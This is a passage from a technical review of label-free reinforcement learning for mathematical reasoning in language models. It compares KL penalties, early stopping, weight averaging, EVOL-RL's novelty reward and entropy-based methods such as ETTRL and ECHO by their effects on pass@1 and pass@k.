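The forward KL penalty becomes infinite if the probability of any response the base model can give drops to zero. When we repeat the optimization with this penalty, every response keeps at least a fraction β/(1+β) of its original probability. At β = 0.005, the correct answer on Problem B ends at a probability of about 0.05%, so 256 attempts would find it about 12% of the time. The ordinary penalty would leave that answer's probability at 3 × 10⁻⁸⁸.

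However, forward KL doesn't improve the trade-off on a single problem. Forward and reverse KL both shrink all the minority answers in proportion, so for any given majority share, the correct answer has the same probability under either penalty. Forward KL is much easier to tune, though, because a small coefficient has a noticeable effect, whereas under reverse KL it has almost none.

Forward KL has worked in training with true labels. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that forward KL and the related Jensen–Shannon divergence improved both pass@1 and pass@k. It describes forward KL as rehearsal of what the model had already learned. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) also found forward KL clearly better than the usual reverse KL, in a method that builds its reference from the current policy. In that method, reverse KL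 forces the model to imitate an imperfect reference, while forward KL mainly stops it from dropping plausible tokens.

There seem to be no published label-free runs with forward KL, a much larger β or a periodically reset reference. This gap matters because the negative results cover only the weakest version of the KL penalty. A reset reference would probably be a poor choice for pass@k, because each reset lowers the floor on an answer's probability to a fraction of its probability under the current model.

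A forward KL penalty would have a different effect under majority voting than with true labels when the majority answer is wrong. True labels reward the correct answer even if it is rare, so the penalty only has to keep it likely enough for the model to eventually sample it. Under majority voting, only the penalty counteracts the correct answer's decline, and its probability stays below its starting level unless the vote changes.

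### Training on few problems

Using a small problem set is another way to stay close to the base model. In experiments by He and colleagues, training was stable on sets of up to 128 problems and unstable on larger ones. These runs all lasted 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. The 32-problem runs stayed stable and the 512-problem runs failed with all three random seeds.

The model saw each problem 600 times when training on 32 problems, but fewer than 40 times when training on 512. He et al. suggest that the model overfits a small set through local changes that leave its general behaviour mostly intact. In support, they found that its KL divergence from the reference model after 600 steps was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

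These values are almost certainly averages per token. The majority-vote reward in the 32-problem run approached 1, and moving all probability onto the majority answer requires a KL divergence from the base model of 0.69 nats per response, even when that answer starts at 50%. A model can therefore drift little and still lose every minority answer on the training problems.

The benefit depends on which problems are used to measure it. In a further experiment, He and colleagues trained on 32 problems for which the base model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was right, and the model was approaching full agreement. Nearly every rollout on those problems was therefore wrong, so pass@k must have been close to zero for moderate k. Yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved, another case in which sharpening on wrong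 answers helped on other problems.

This matters for test-time training, where the model trains on the same problems the user wants solved. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and stayed up on both that test and AIME 2024, and they call such training a safe application. Wang and colleagues report a counterexample from training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The majority answers were wrong almost from the start, agreement rose towards 100%, and validation accuracy fell to zero.

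The experiments suggest that a small training set limits the damage to performance on other problems, but doesn't protect performance on the training problems. Even on other problems, Zhou and colleagues' thirty-problem run showed that pass@1 is better protected than pass@k.

### Stopping early

Stopping a run early has much the same effect on a single problem as a fixed KL penalty. In the moving-reference calculation, three updates at β = 1 lead to the same distribution as a fixed reference with β = 1/3. Either way, the majority answer gains share and all the others shrink by the same factor. Early stopping takes less compute, but it requires knowing when to stop.

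Chen and colleagues' results with true labels show why stopping early can be worthwhile. In the run described earlier, the last fifteen passes through the data lowered pass@256 and barely raised pass@1. Over those passes, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while pass@1 on MATH-500 stayed at around 72%. Over the whole run, the share of problems with seven or eight correct rollouts out of eight grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. Much of the late training therefore made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

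They make the point precisely with the derivative of pass@k on a problem with success rate p:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For large k, this falls very quickly as p rises. If the true success rate is 1/8, pass@256 is so close to 1 that making the correct answer more common cannot noticeably raise it. Chen and colleagues conclude that a problem with at least one correct rollout in eight has almost nothing left to gain. This is slightly too strong, because a problem with a much lower success rate can produce a correct rollout by chance. A problem with a 1% success rate yields at least one correct rollout in eight about 8% of the time, and its pass@256 is only 0.92.

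Their intervention supports the general argument. When they trained only on problems where all eight rollouts were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered pass@256, and the drop grew as the success rate rose.

Label-free training cannot use this intervention, because without labels there is no way to identify the problems that have no correct rollouts. On those problems the majority answer is always wrong. A shorter run is still possible, but the majority-vote reward is no guide to when to stop, because it keeps rising after accuracy has begun to fall.

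He et al. propose using the "model collapse step", the point at which reward accuracy drops below 1%, to judge how suitable a base model is for reinforcement learning. They suggest that short diagnostic runs could guide early stopping. The diagnostic problems need labels, because reward accuracy is measured against an answer key, although they list the measure as needing no ground truth.

Stopping just before collapse would also be too late to protect pass@k. In Zhou and colleagues' TTRL run on MATH-500, correct minority answers were disappearing while pass@1 was still rising, so the best stopping point for pass@16 is probably well before the best one for pass@1. Their 30-step run on a 35-billion-parameter model improved both measures, which hints that short runs can avoid harming pass@16, but that model was also much larger than the others they tested.

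### Averaging old and new weights

Weight averaging lets training run its course and then combines the result with an earlier checkpoint. With early weights $w_0$ and later weights $w_t$, the new model has weights

$$w = \delta\,w_0 + (1-\delta)\,w_t$$

Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B for ten passes over 30,000 maths problems with worked solutions. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@k for larger k peaked early and then declined. They then averaged each later checkpoint with the one from the end of the first pass, mostly with equal weights (δ = 1/2), and this largely reversed the decline. The averaged model could beat the last checkpoint on pass@1 and the early checkpoint on pass@k.

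Weight averaging improves on the compromise that a KL penalty or early stopping gives in the worked example. Dang and colleagues found that stopping at peak pass@k, or sampling at a higher temperature, preserved variety but gave a lower pass@1. Averaging the weights lowered the average error rate and also made success rates more even across problems. It also helped with realistic methods of choosing among the samples. With majority voting or a separate scoring model, the averaged Gemma model did 5–7% better on MATH-500 than the final checkpoint.

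They estimated pass@k with a biased shortcut instead of the standard estimator, but with 100 samples per problem and k up to 32, the error is unlikely to explain the pattern.

The main uncertainty is whether the result transfers. All of this evidence comes from fine-tuning on worked solutions, followed in some tests by reinforcement learning with true labels. A later checkpoint from supervised training has learned more about how to reach correct answers. One from majority-vote training has also become more confident in its wrong ones, and averaging might retain some of that confidence. (Co-rewarding also averages weights over time, but for a slowly updated teacher that supplies pseudo-labels.)

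An even simpler alternative is to keep the base model and split the attempts between it and the sharpened model. In the worked example, if the base model and the fully sharpened model each make eight of the sixteen attempts, at least one attempt is correct on Problem A every time and on Problem B 57% of the time. The average pass@16 is 0.78, compared with 0.50 for the sharpened model alone and 0.91 for the base model alone. This method requires storing a second set of weights, and it doesn't help later training on the sharpened model's own rollouts. But it keeps the whole gain in pass@1 and most of the base model's pass@16 without changing the training, so it is a useful baseline for more elaborate remedies.

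## Rewarding novel reasoning within the majority and the minority: EVOL-RL

Staying close to the base model can at best preserve its existing variety. Zhou and colleagues designed EVOL-RL to increase that variety. It keeps TTRL's majority vote but gives higher rewards to rollouts whose reasoning differs from the rest, in both the majority and the minority.

### From similarity to reward

As in TTRL, the most common answer among 64 rollouts becomes the pseudo-label, and 32 of those rollouts go into the update. A rollout is valid if it ends with a boxed answer containing a digit, and invalid rollouts get a reward of −1. Valid rollouts belong to the majority group if their answers match the pseudo-label and to the minority group otherwise.

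A separate embedding model then turns the reasoning in each rollout into a vector, so that the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the reasoning is. For rollout i, let $\bar{s}_i$ be its average similarity to the other members of its own group, and $m_i$ its highest similarity to any other rollout in either group. Its novelty is

$$u_i = 1 - (0.5\,\bar{s}_i + 0.5\,m_i)$$

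The average lowers the score of typical reasoning, and the maximum lowers the score of near-copies. EVOL-RL next rescales novelty within each group, so that the least novel member gets 0 and the most novel gets 1:

$$\tilde{u}_i = \frac{u_i - u_{\min}}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}, \qquad r_i = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde{u}_i & \text{in the majority} \\ -1 + 0.5\,\tilde{u}_i & \text{in the minority} \end{cases}$$

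Majority rewards therefore lie between 0.5 and 1, and minority rewards between −1 and −0.5, so even the least novel majority rollout receives a full point more than the most novel minority rollout.

In the worked example, five of the ten rollouts on Problem B give the popular wrong answer, one is correct, and four make other mistakes. Suppose four of the popular wrong solutions have a similarity of 0.90 to one another and 0.86 to the fifth. In the minority, the four solutions with other mistakes have a similarity of 0.70 to one another and 0.60 to the correct one. Similarities between the majority and the minority are lower still.

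| Rollouts | Mean similarity | Maximum similarity | Novelty | Rescaled | Reward | Advantage | Advantage under TTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular wrong answer, usual reasoning (4) | 0.890 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.84 | +1 |
| Popular wrong answer, unusual reasoning (1) | 0.860 | 0.86 | 0.140 | 1 | 1 | +1.48 | +1 |
| Correct answer (1) | 0.600 | 0.60 | 0.400 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.45 | −1 |
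| Other mistakes (4) | 0.675 | 0.70 | 0.313 | 0 | −1 | −1.10 | −1 |

The correct rollout still gets a negative advantage, but one less than half as large as under TTRL. The penalty is smaller only because the rollout is unusual. If one of the mistakes had been the unusual one, it would have received −0.45 and the correct rollout −1.10.

The rescaling also magnifies small differences. In the majority group, a novelty gap of 0.035 became a reward gap of half a point. If the fifth solution's similarity to the others had been 0.899 instead of 0.86, the novelty gap would have been less than 0.001, but the rewards would not have changed.

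GRPO magnifies the differences a second time when all the rollouts agree. TTRL gives such a group no reward signal. Under EVOL-RL, the rewards run from 0.5 to 1, and GRPO rescales them to a standard deviation of 1. The reward signal then depends entirely on novelty and is just as strong when the rollouts are nearly alike. This makes a uniform set of responses unstable, as Zhou and colleagues intend, but it also lets trivial differences affect training on problems the model has mastered.

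When all rollouts but one agree on an answer, the remaining rollout is the only member of the minority and therefore its least novel member. The published formula gives it a rescaled novelty of 0 and a reward of −1, the same as an invalid response. Even if its answer is correct, it gets no novelty credit, although an answer that appears only once is close to disappearing.

EVOL-RL also adds a policy entropy bonus to GRPO, with a weight of 0.003, and uses asymmetric clipping, which lets one update increase a token's probability by up to 28% instead of the usual 20%. This upper limit only affects rollouts with a positive advantage, so raising it mainly helps the majority.

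### Does the score measure reasoning or wording?

The novelty reward is only useful if the embeddings pick up differences in method. Zhou et al. used another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to check whether pairs of solutions from the most similar and least similar thirds for each problem used the same mathematical approach. Its judgments matched the similarity ranking on 83.9% of the pairs, with higher agreement on dissimilar pairs (90.6%) than on similar ones (77.2%). The test excluded the middle third, where the distinction is hardest.

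Zhou and colleagues also had the same model reword 300 solutions while preserving every step. The rewordings had an average similarity of 0.834 to the originals, compared with 0.681 between different solutions to the same problem. Rewording alone therefore reduced similarity by 0.166 from a perfect score, about half the 0.319 reduction between different solutions, though Zhou and colleagues conclude that its effect is marginal. On a problem where every rollout uses the same method, the rescaling would give the full bonus to the rollout with the most unusual wording.

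Embeddings still measure novelty better than short word sequences do. In *ExTra* (2026), which adds a novelty reward to a correctness reward, using embeddings instead of word sequences raised pass@16 by 5.0 points but pass@1 by only 1.0. The choice of embedding model seems to matter less. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their Qwen embeddings with OpenAI's, pass@16 on AIME 2024 fell from 43.2% to 39.7%, compared with 27.0% without a novelty reward.

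### A theorem that needs the right answers

Zhou and colleagues support the design with a theorem about a simplified objective:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\,[r(y)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,[d(y,y')]$$

Here 𝔼 stands for the average over responses y and y′ that the model samples independently. The reward r(y) is 1 if response y is correct and 0 otherwise, d(y, y′) measures how different two responses are, and λ sets how much variety counts. They assume that the correct responses fall into at least two "modes", or distinct approaches. Two different responses in the same mode differ by $D_{\text{in}}$, and two in different modes differ by a larger amount, $D_{\text{out}}$. If λ is below $1/(2D_{\max})$, where $D_{\max}$ is the largest difference between any two responses, every optimal policy gives only correct responses and uses every mode. A mode containing $N_m$ responses gets a share proportional to

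$$\frac{1}{(D_{\text{out}} - D_{\text{in}}) + D_{\text{in}}/N_m}$$

so larger modes get somewhat more. Without the variety term, any distribution over correct responses is optimal, including one that always uses the same approach.

The proof assumes that r measures true correctness. In label-free training, r measures agreement with the vote, so the same argument leads to a policy that uses every available approach to the majority answer and never gives another. On Problem B, the majority answer is wrong, so this policy's pass@k would be zero for every k.

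The upper limit on λ is what removes the minority. With one majority response and one minority response that differ by D, the best probability for the majority response is 1 as long as λD is at most 1/2, and above that it is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4\lambda D}$$

At λD = 1, the minority response keeps a probability of 25%. Stronger novelty could in principle preserve minority answers, though it would lower pass@1. EVOL-RL's separate reward bands prevent this by design. Its rescaling also has no counterpart in the theorem, which uses a fixed weight on variety.

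The rise in pass@16 is puzzling because majority rollouts share one answer. Reaching that answer in a hundred ways helps pass@k on that problem no more than reaching it in one way.

### Results against TTRL and the base model

In the main experiments, EVOL-RL scored on average 5.3 points higher than TTRL on pass@1 and 11.8 points higher on pass@16. The table compares EVOL-RL with the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, using the same training sets and tests as the earlier table for TTRL. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@16 as percentages.

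| Test | Base model | EVOL-RL on the MATH training set | EVOL-RL on MATH-500 | EVOL-RL on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67.4 / 89.6 | 80.0 / 93.3 | 79.8 / 93.8 | 79.6 / 93.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 20.7 / 47.6 | 19.0 / 43.2 | 20.6 / 40.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 17.5 / 39.9 | 16.1 / 41.9 | 17.1 / 42.0 |
| AMC | 39.3 / 75.2 | 51.4 / 80.3 | 50.3 / 82.2 | 49.9 / 80.9 |
| GPQA | 34.4 / 85.6 | 37.2 / 88.7 | 38.8 / 89.1 | 38.0 / 87.8 |

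Both measures improve in all fifteen comparisons, by an average of 9.7 points for pass@1 and 7.1 for pass@16. (These are the figures in the October 2026 version. The earlier *On the Evolution of Language Models without Labels* gave 16.4% and 37.9% for AIME 2025 after training on AIME 2024, and the current abstract still quotes those numbers.)

The 8-billion-parameter model is an exception. After EVOL-RL training on AIME 2024, its pass@16 on those same problems was 38.1%, slightly below the base model's 39.4%. The gap is less than half a problem on a thirty-problem test, and TTRL lowered pass@16 to 20.0% in the same setting, so EVOL-RL still prevented nearly all of the loss. But it did not increase coverage on the problems it trained on, where a test-time user would most want an increase.

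Results on other models point the same way. On OctoThinker-8B, from a different model family, EVOL-RL raised pass@16 above the base model's on four tests and matched it on GPQA. In the short run on a 35-billion-parameter model, EVOL-RL beat TTRL in pass@16 by 2.2 points on AIME 2024 and 3.5 on AIME 2025, a difference of about one problem on each test.

A higher pass@1 tends to raise pass@16 by itself, so comparisons are most informative when pass@1 barely differs. After training on MATH-500, TTRL and EVOL-RL had nearly the same pass@1 on that set (79.3% and 79.8%), but their pass@16 was 83.2% and 93.8%. With OctoThinker, TTRL and EVOL-RL scored 63.8% and 63.2% on pass@1, but 76.4% and 86.3% on pass@16.

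### Where the extra correct answers come from

One possible source is the credit for unusual minority rollouts. Suppose the majority's share of the rollouts is q and rescaled novelty averages 0.5 in both groups. The mean reward is then 0.75q − 0.75(1 − q), or 1.5q − 0.75. The most novel minority rollout gets a reward of −0.5, which is above that mean whenever q is less than 1/6. So on problems where even the most common answer is rare, GRPO makes the most unusual minority responses more likely. In He and colleagues' single-problem tests, for example, the majority share started at 7% to 15%. When the majority share is larger, the credit only reduces the penalty, as in the worked table.

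The MATH-500 run provides the strongest evidence that correct minority answers survive under EVOL-RL. Among problems with a wrong majority answer, the share with at least one correct rollout rose from 45.3% at step 40 to 55.5% at step 105, while it fell under TTRL. Pass@1 was similar in the two runs at step 105, so differences in which problems still had a wrong majority are unlikely to explain much of the gap in that share.

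However, the size of the rise depends heavily on which checkpoints are compared. Over the whole run, from step 0 to step 180, the share went from 50.1% to 50.9%. The TTRL run started from the same base model, but its step-0 share was 46.6%, so differences of three or four points can arise from sampling alone. EVOL-RL appears to have kept correct minority answers available without making them more common. Zhou and colleagues also say that the method does not guarantee that a wrong majority will be overturned.

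The other possible source is transfer between problems through the shared weights. A model that learns to try several approaches on a problem it can already solve may also do so on a problem where its usual approach fails. Rewarding variety within the majority could then raise pass@k on other problems, even though it can't do so directly on the problem used for training.

Training with true labels helps test whether EVOL-RL's gains come from protecting minorities, because the reward then never penalizes a correct answer for being in the minority. Zhou and colleagues added the novelty reward, entropy term and asymmetric clipping to ordinary GRPO on the MATH training set. Compared with GRPO alone, pass@16 rose by 12.7 points on AIME 2024 and 9.0 on AIME 2025, and pass@1 rose by 8.5 and 7.1. After label-free training on the same set, EVOL-RL beat TTRL by 24.4 and 11.3 points in pass@16, and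 by 8.6 and 10.7 in pass@1. Much of the benefit therefore remains when there are no wrong majorities to guard against, which favours transfer as the main explanation. Protecting minorities may also contribute, since the pass@16 gap on AIME 2024 is larger without labels.

Longer reasoning may account for the transfer as much as more varied reasoning does. In EVOL-RL runs, response length and policy entropy first fall, as they do under TTRL, and then recover at what Zhou and colleagues call the "evolving point". Between steps 40 and 105 of the MATH-500 run, the average response grew from 593 tokens to 1,983, while TTRL's shrank from 524 to 488. Accuracy on AIME 2025 recovered at the same time. A model that writes three times as much can check its work and try alternatives within a single response, which would raise pass@1 as well as pass@16. A run that controlled for length would help separate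 the two effects.

Zhou and colleagues found some direct evidence of new approaches when they used a large Qwen model to compare pairs of correct solutions to AIME 2024 problems. It classified 11.1% of the base model's pairs and 22.2% of the final model's pairs as using different approaches. They call the result exploratory, since there were only 25 and 51 pairs, respectively, and the difference depends on a few cases.

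*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) examines transfer more closely, in models trained on puzzles and tested on maths. On 16 hard problems that only the run with a novelty bonus solved, 11 of that run's 512 attempts contained "recovery" reasoning patterns, compared with none of the plain run's 512. The patterns appeared in 3 of the novelty-bonus run's 24 successful attempts and 8 of its 488 failures. The higher rate among successes suggests that recovery may help, but it accounts for only a small part of the gain, since 21 of the 24 successes lacked these patterns.

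Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, reward variety only where the vote is probably right. When the majority share is high, their method adds a small bonus for majority rollouts that are unusually long or short. Minority rollouts get no novelty bonus. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the method's average pass@16 over six tests was 70.0%, against 63.3% for the base model and 51.3% for TTRL. The result fits the transfer explanation, but much of the improvement could come from verification, since the method also trains the model to verify answers and uses those checks to choose pseudo-labels on uncertain problems.

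### Which components matter

Removing the novelty reward from the MATH-500 run cut pass@16 from 43.2% to 27.0% on AIME 2024 and from 41.9% to 34.8% on AIME 2025. Without that reward, EVOL-RL is TTRL with an entropy term and asymmetric clipping, and on AIME 2024 it did no better than plain TTRL, which scored 28.0%. So when training on MATH-500, most of EVOL-RL's gain on the hardest problems comes from the novelty reward.

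The ranking changes when the training set is AIME 2024, where removing the entropy term or the asymmetric clipping hurt several measures more than removing the novelty reward did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the value of each component depends on how much variation the training problems already produce. This is plausible, since the novelty reward can only rank rollouts that the model has sampled. It also means that the gains don't come from the novelty reward alone, and that the best combination for a new dataset is hard to predict.

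More novelty is not always better. Zhou and colleagues varied the width of the reward bands (0.5 by default) in the MATH-500 run. The table shows pass@16 averaged over MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA. The base model's average is 59.4%.

| Width of each band | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass@16 | 58.0 | 67.0 | 61.8 | 56.1 | 52.0 |

At a width of 1.5 the bands meet, and beyond that a novel minority rollout can get a higher reward than a routine majority one. At a width of 2, pass@1 on MATH-500 was 36.4%, far below the base model's 67.4%. Both pass@1 and pass@k got worse, presumably because unusual responses are mostly wrong. That differs from the simplified objective, in which strong novelty might lower pass@1 but raise pass@k.

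Work with true labels also suggests that the strength and placement of the novelty bonus matter. *ExTra* found that a moderate novelty weight improved both pass@1 and pass@16, while a weight five times larger substantially hurt performance. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) reports that adding a novelty bonus directly to the reward made results worse, and instead gives the bonus to separate explorer models.

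### An unfavourable independent test, and larger k

There seems to be only one independent test of EVOL-RL, and its results are much worse. Hao, Duan and colleagues (2026) used EVOL-RL as a baseline in *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies*. On four models, EVOL-RL's average pass@1 over nine benchmarks was above the base model's but 0.7 to 1.4 points below TTRL's. On the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, they also measured pass@32, which averaged 57.8% for EVOL-RL, 60.9% for TTRL and 62.4% for the base model. They interpret the drop, together with shrinking responses, as policy collapse.

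The difference in average pass@32 comes entirely from MATH-500, where EVOL-RL scored 4.0% on both pass@1 and pass@32, while the base model's pass@32 was 45.0%. Over the other eight benchmarks, all three averages are within 0.1 points of 64.5%. The MATH-500 result is odd because the same maths-trained model had a pass@32 of 41.0% on AMC 2023, a harder test. A real collapse should have affected both benchmarks, so a problem with answer formatting or extraction may have contributed.

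The training settings were also very different. Hao and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times higher than Zhou and colleagues did, and took the vote over 16 rollouts per problem instead of 64. They set the clipping limit to 0.2 for the methods they compared, so their version of EVOL-RL apparently lacked the raised upper limit, and they mention no entropy term in their description of it. The test is therefore weak evidence against the complete published method, but it suggests that the novelty reward is not robust to changes in the rest of the setup. Running the published settings on Qwen3-0.6B would show whether the model or the configuration was responsible for the result.

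Zhou and colleagues report pass@k only up to k = 16, and the gains may not extend to larger k. If EVOL-RL makes moderately rare answers more common but loses the rarest ones, pass@k could fall only at high k, as Chen and colleagues found late in labelled training. Zhou and colleagues could calculate pass@32 from the 32 rollouts per problem they already have, but checking for a loss at k = 256 would require new samples from both the trained and base models.

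## Entropy bonuses and entropy-guided sampling: ETTRL and ECHO

EVOL-RL adds a small entropy bonus to its novelty reward. ETTRL and ECHO rely on entropy more heavily. They use the model's uncertainty to decide where to branch into new attempts and how strongly to update, but they don't reward higher entropy.

### Where a bonus and a vote settle

Policy entropy at one position in a response is −Σ p(a) ln p(a), summed over the possible next tokens. It is zero when one token is certain. An entropy bonus encourages higher entropy by adding λ times this quantity to the training objective. Majority voting works against this by making the most common answer more likely, and λ sets the balance between the two.

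Take one position in a response, and let A(a) be the average advantage of rollouts that continue with token a. If these averages stay fixed, training maximizes

$$\sum_a p(a)\,A(a) - \lambda\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p(a) \propto e^{A(a)/\lambda}$$

Two tokens whose average advantages differ by Δ therefore settle at odds of $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$ to 1. The table shows the less favoured token's share when there are only two tokens.

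| Δ | λ = 0.003 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 3.4% | 47.5% | 49.8% |
| 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 26.9% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 11.9% |

The bottom row applies to a token that decides between the majority answer and another one, since GRPO gives the two answers advantages at least 2 apart. At EVOL-RL's weight of λ = 0.003, the bonus has no lasting effect on that choice. It still evens out choices that don't affect the reward, such as the one between "so" and "therefore".

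At λ = 1 the minority answer keeps 12%, but the model also chooses almost at random between tokens that differ by 0.1, and a real vocabulary contains thousands of bad tokens. *ETTRL* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that an entropy term tends either to do nothing or to make entropy explode.

The balance point also does not depend on the base model. A KL penalty keeps the minority answers in their original proportions, whereas an entropy bonus makes all answers with the same advantage equally likely, however implausible they are. A weak bonus can still slow the loss of diversity over a short run, and removing the bonus from EVOL-RL lowered every score.

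### High entropy with a single answer

Suppose a response has ten tokens. Before training on Problem B, the first nine are fixed and the last gives the answer. The last token is the popular wrong answer 50% of the time, and the correct answer and four other wrong answers each appear 10% of the time. Its entropy is 1.50 nats, so the average over the ten tokens is 0.15 nats.

After training, the model always gives the popular wrong answer, so pass@16 has fallen from 0.815 to zero. But each of the first nine tokens is now one of two equally likely synonyms, with an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Average token entropy has quadrupled to 0.62 nats, and the model can write 512 different responses instead of six.

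*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a computed example in which token entropy rises from 6.85 to 7.27 while entropy over solution strategies falls from 2.77 to 2.14.

Entropy is also a poor guide to the performance of trained models. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods that use true labels and found that ranking them by entropy gave a different order from ranking them by accuracy or pass@64. One of them, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training and still got 71.0% on MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter model.

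### What moves entropy: covariance and clipping

Two findings from training in general explain why entropy usually falls. Cui and colleagues (2025) traced the fall to a covariance. As *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) states the result, a small change $\Delta z_a$ in each token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) changes entropy by about

$$\Delta H \approx -\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim p}(\ln p_a,\ \Delta z_a)$$

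Entropy falls when the update favours tokens that are already likely. According to *ENVS* (2026), Cui and colleagues found a positive covariance throughout training with four different algorithms. A summary of their work, *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reports that in the first twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and accuracy made 76% of its eventual gain. According to *No Free Lunch* (2025), they fitted the relation between accuracy R and entropy H as R = −a exp(H) + b. Accuracy therefore reaches its maximum, b − a, when entropy falls to zero.

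The formula shows why diversity is harder to keep with majority voting than with true labels. On Problem B, if logits move in proportion to the GRPO advantages, the covariance over answers is −0.27 with an answer key, so entropy rises at first as the rare correct answer becomes more likely. With majority voting the covariance is +0.80, so entropy falls. The covariance over answers can never be negative as long as the vote picks the model's most likely answer.

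The other finding is that GRPO's upper clipping limit lowers entropy and its lower limit raises it. Clipping keeps one update from changing a token's probability by more than a set fraction, usually 20% in either direction. A token at 90% can't grow by 20% without exceeding 100%, so the upper limit never restrains it, but a token at 1% has to stop at 1.2%. The upper limit therefore mostly holds back rare tokens, while the lower limit mostly keeps them from falling further.

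Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, prove both effects for a simplified model in which one token dominates at each position. This describes real models fairly well. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. When they trained with random rewards, which carry no information about answers, entropy still fell with both clipping limits at the usual 20%, because the upper limit had the stronger effect.

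In three training runs per setting with true labels, removing the upper limit raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average pass@32 over four maths tests from 53.5% to 58.5%, while average accuracy barely moved (38.0% and 38.2%). Removing the lower limit reduced pass@32 to 50.2% and accuracy to 35.6%.

Park and colleagues did not test self-generated rewards. Under majority voting, raising the upper limit mainly helps the majority answer, as in EVOL-RL. Only a tighter lower limit would slow the loss of the correct answer to Problem B, and it would not stop the loss, because the limits reset with each new batch of rollouts. EVOL-RL tested the raised upper limit without labels and found that removing it lowered every score.

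### ETTRL: branching where the model is unsure

ETTRL changes how TTRL samples its rollouts and how it computes advantages. For sampling, the model first writes M complete responses. The method finds the N most uncertain tokens in each, and from each of those points the model writes B new continuations, for a total of M(1 + BN) rollouts. Liu and colleagues use M = 12, N = 2 and B = 2, which gives 60 rollouts where TTRL has 64. If the branching points are spread evenly, a continuation is on average half as long as a complete response, so the 60 rollouts take as many tokens as 36 complete ones. The percentage saving in time is smaller, because their training software handles fully parallel sampling better.

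Shared beginnings make the votes less independent, however. If the votes of two rollouts from the same starting response have a correlation of ρ, the 60 rollouts are equivalent to about 60/(1 + 4ρ) independent ones. That is better than 36 independent rollouts only if ρ is below 1/6. Better sampling reduces the chance error in the vote, but it can't correct the other error that Wang and colleagues describe, in which the model's most probable answer is wrong.

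The second change deals with overconfidence early in training. When the majority answer has a share q of the rollouts, each majority rollout gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$. That is 3 at a share of 10% and 0.65 at 70%, so the least reliable votes produce the largest updates. Liu and colleagues tried two corrections:

- Adv-Clip limits all advantages to between −2 and 2. This weakens majorities with a share below 20%. It also helps small minorities, since a lone dissenter among 32 rollouts would otherwise get −5.6.
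- Adv-Res multiplies each advantage by 2 − H/H̄, where H is the response's average token entropy and H̄ is the group's mean. Liu and colleagues limit the adjustment to 20% either way.

Adv-Res gives uncertain responses smaller updates, although ETTRL describes it as an entropy bonus. It therefore reinforces confident majority rollouts more than uncertain ones, which should reduce entropy, and it penalises uncertain minority rollouts less than confident ones.

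The table gives pass@1 for TTRL, branching, Adv-Res and Adv-Clip, in that order.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 / 21.0 / 19.6 / 19.4 | 48.9 / 50.8 / 51.0 / 50.5 | 73.0 / 76.9 / 77.3 / 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.9 / 9.2 / 13.1 / 10.0 | 40.7 / 41.7 / 41.4 / 42.0 | 72.2 / 71.7 / 72.4 / 71.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0 / 16.9 / 13.5 / 13.5 | 32.3 / 35.4 / 36.4 / 34.7 | 63.7 / 59.5 / 61.3 / 63.2 |

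The largest gains are on AIME 2024, the smallest test, with 30 problems. With Llama, branching solved about two more problems on AIME 2024 but about 21 fewer of the 500 on MATH-500. Liu and colleagues say they used greedy decoding, but one pass over 30 problems can only give scores that are multiples of 3.3%. The reported AIME scores are not, so they must be averages over several samples.

ETTRL reports no pass@k and no scores for the untrained models. The method may well raise pass@1 above TTRL's while using less compute for sampling, but the results don't show whether it preserves diversity. In the paper's experiments, raising the sampling temperature, a simpler way to get variety, made the pseudo-labels less accurate, and too high a temperature made training with branching collapse.

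### ECHO: adding confidence to entropy

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, found that ETTRL's branching spends most of its budget on a few responses with long uncertain stretches. Their method works as follows:

1. At each position, ECHO computes the entropy and a confidence score, defined as the mean probability of the k most likely tokens. High entropy increases the number of branches and high confidence reduces it, within a range of one to four. Each branch starts with a different one of the most likely tokens.
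2. ECHO abandons a branch if its confidence drops below a threshold or keeps declining, or if its entropy jumps several times in a row.
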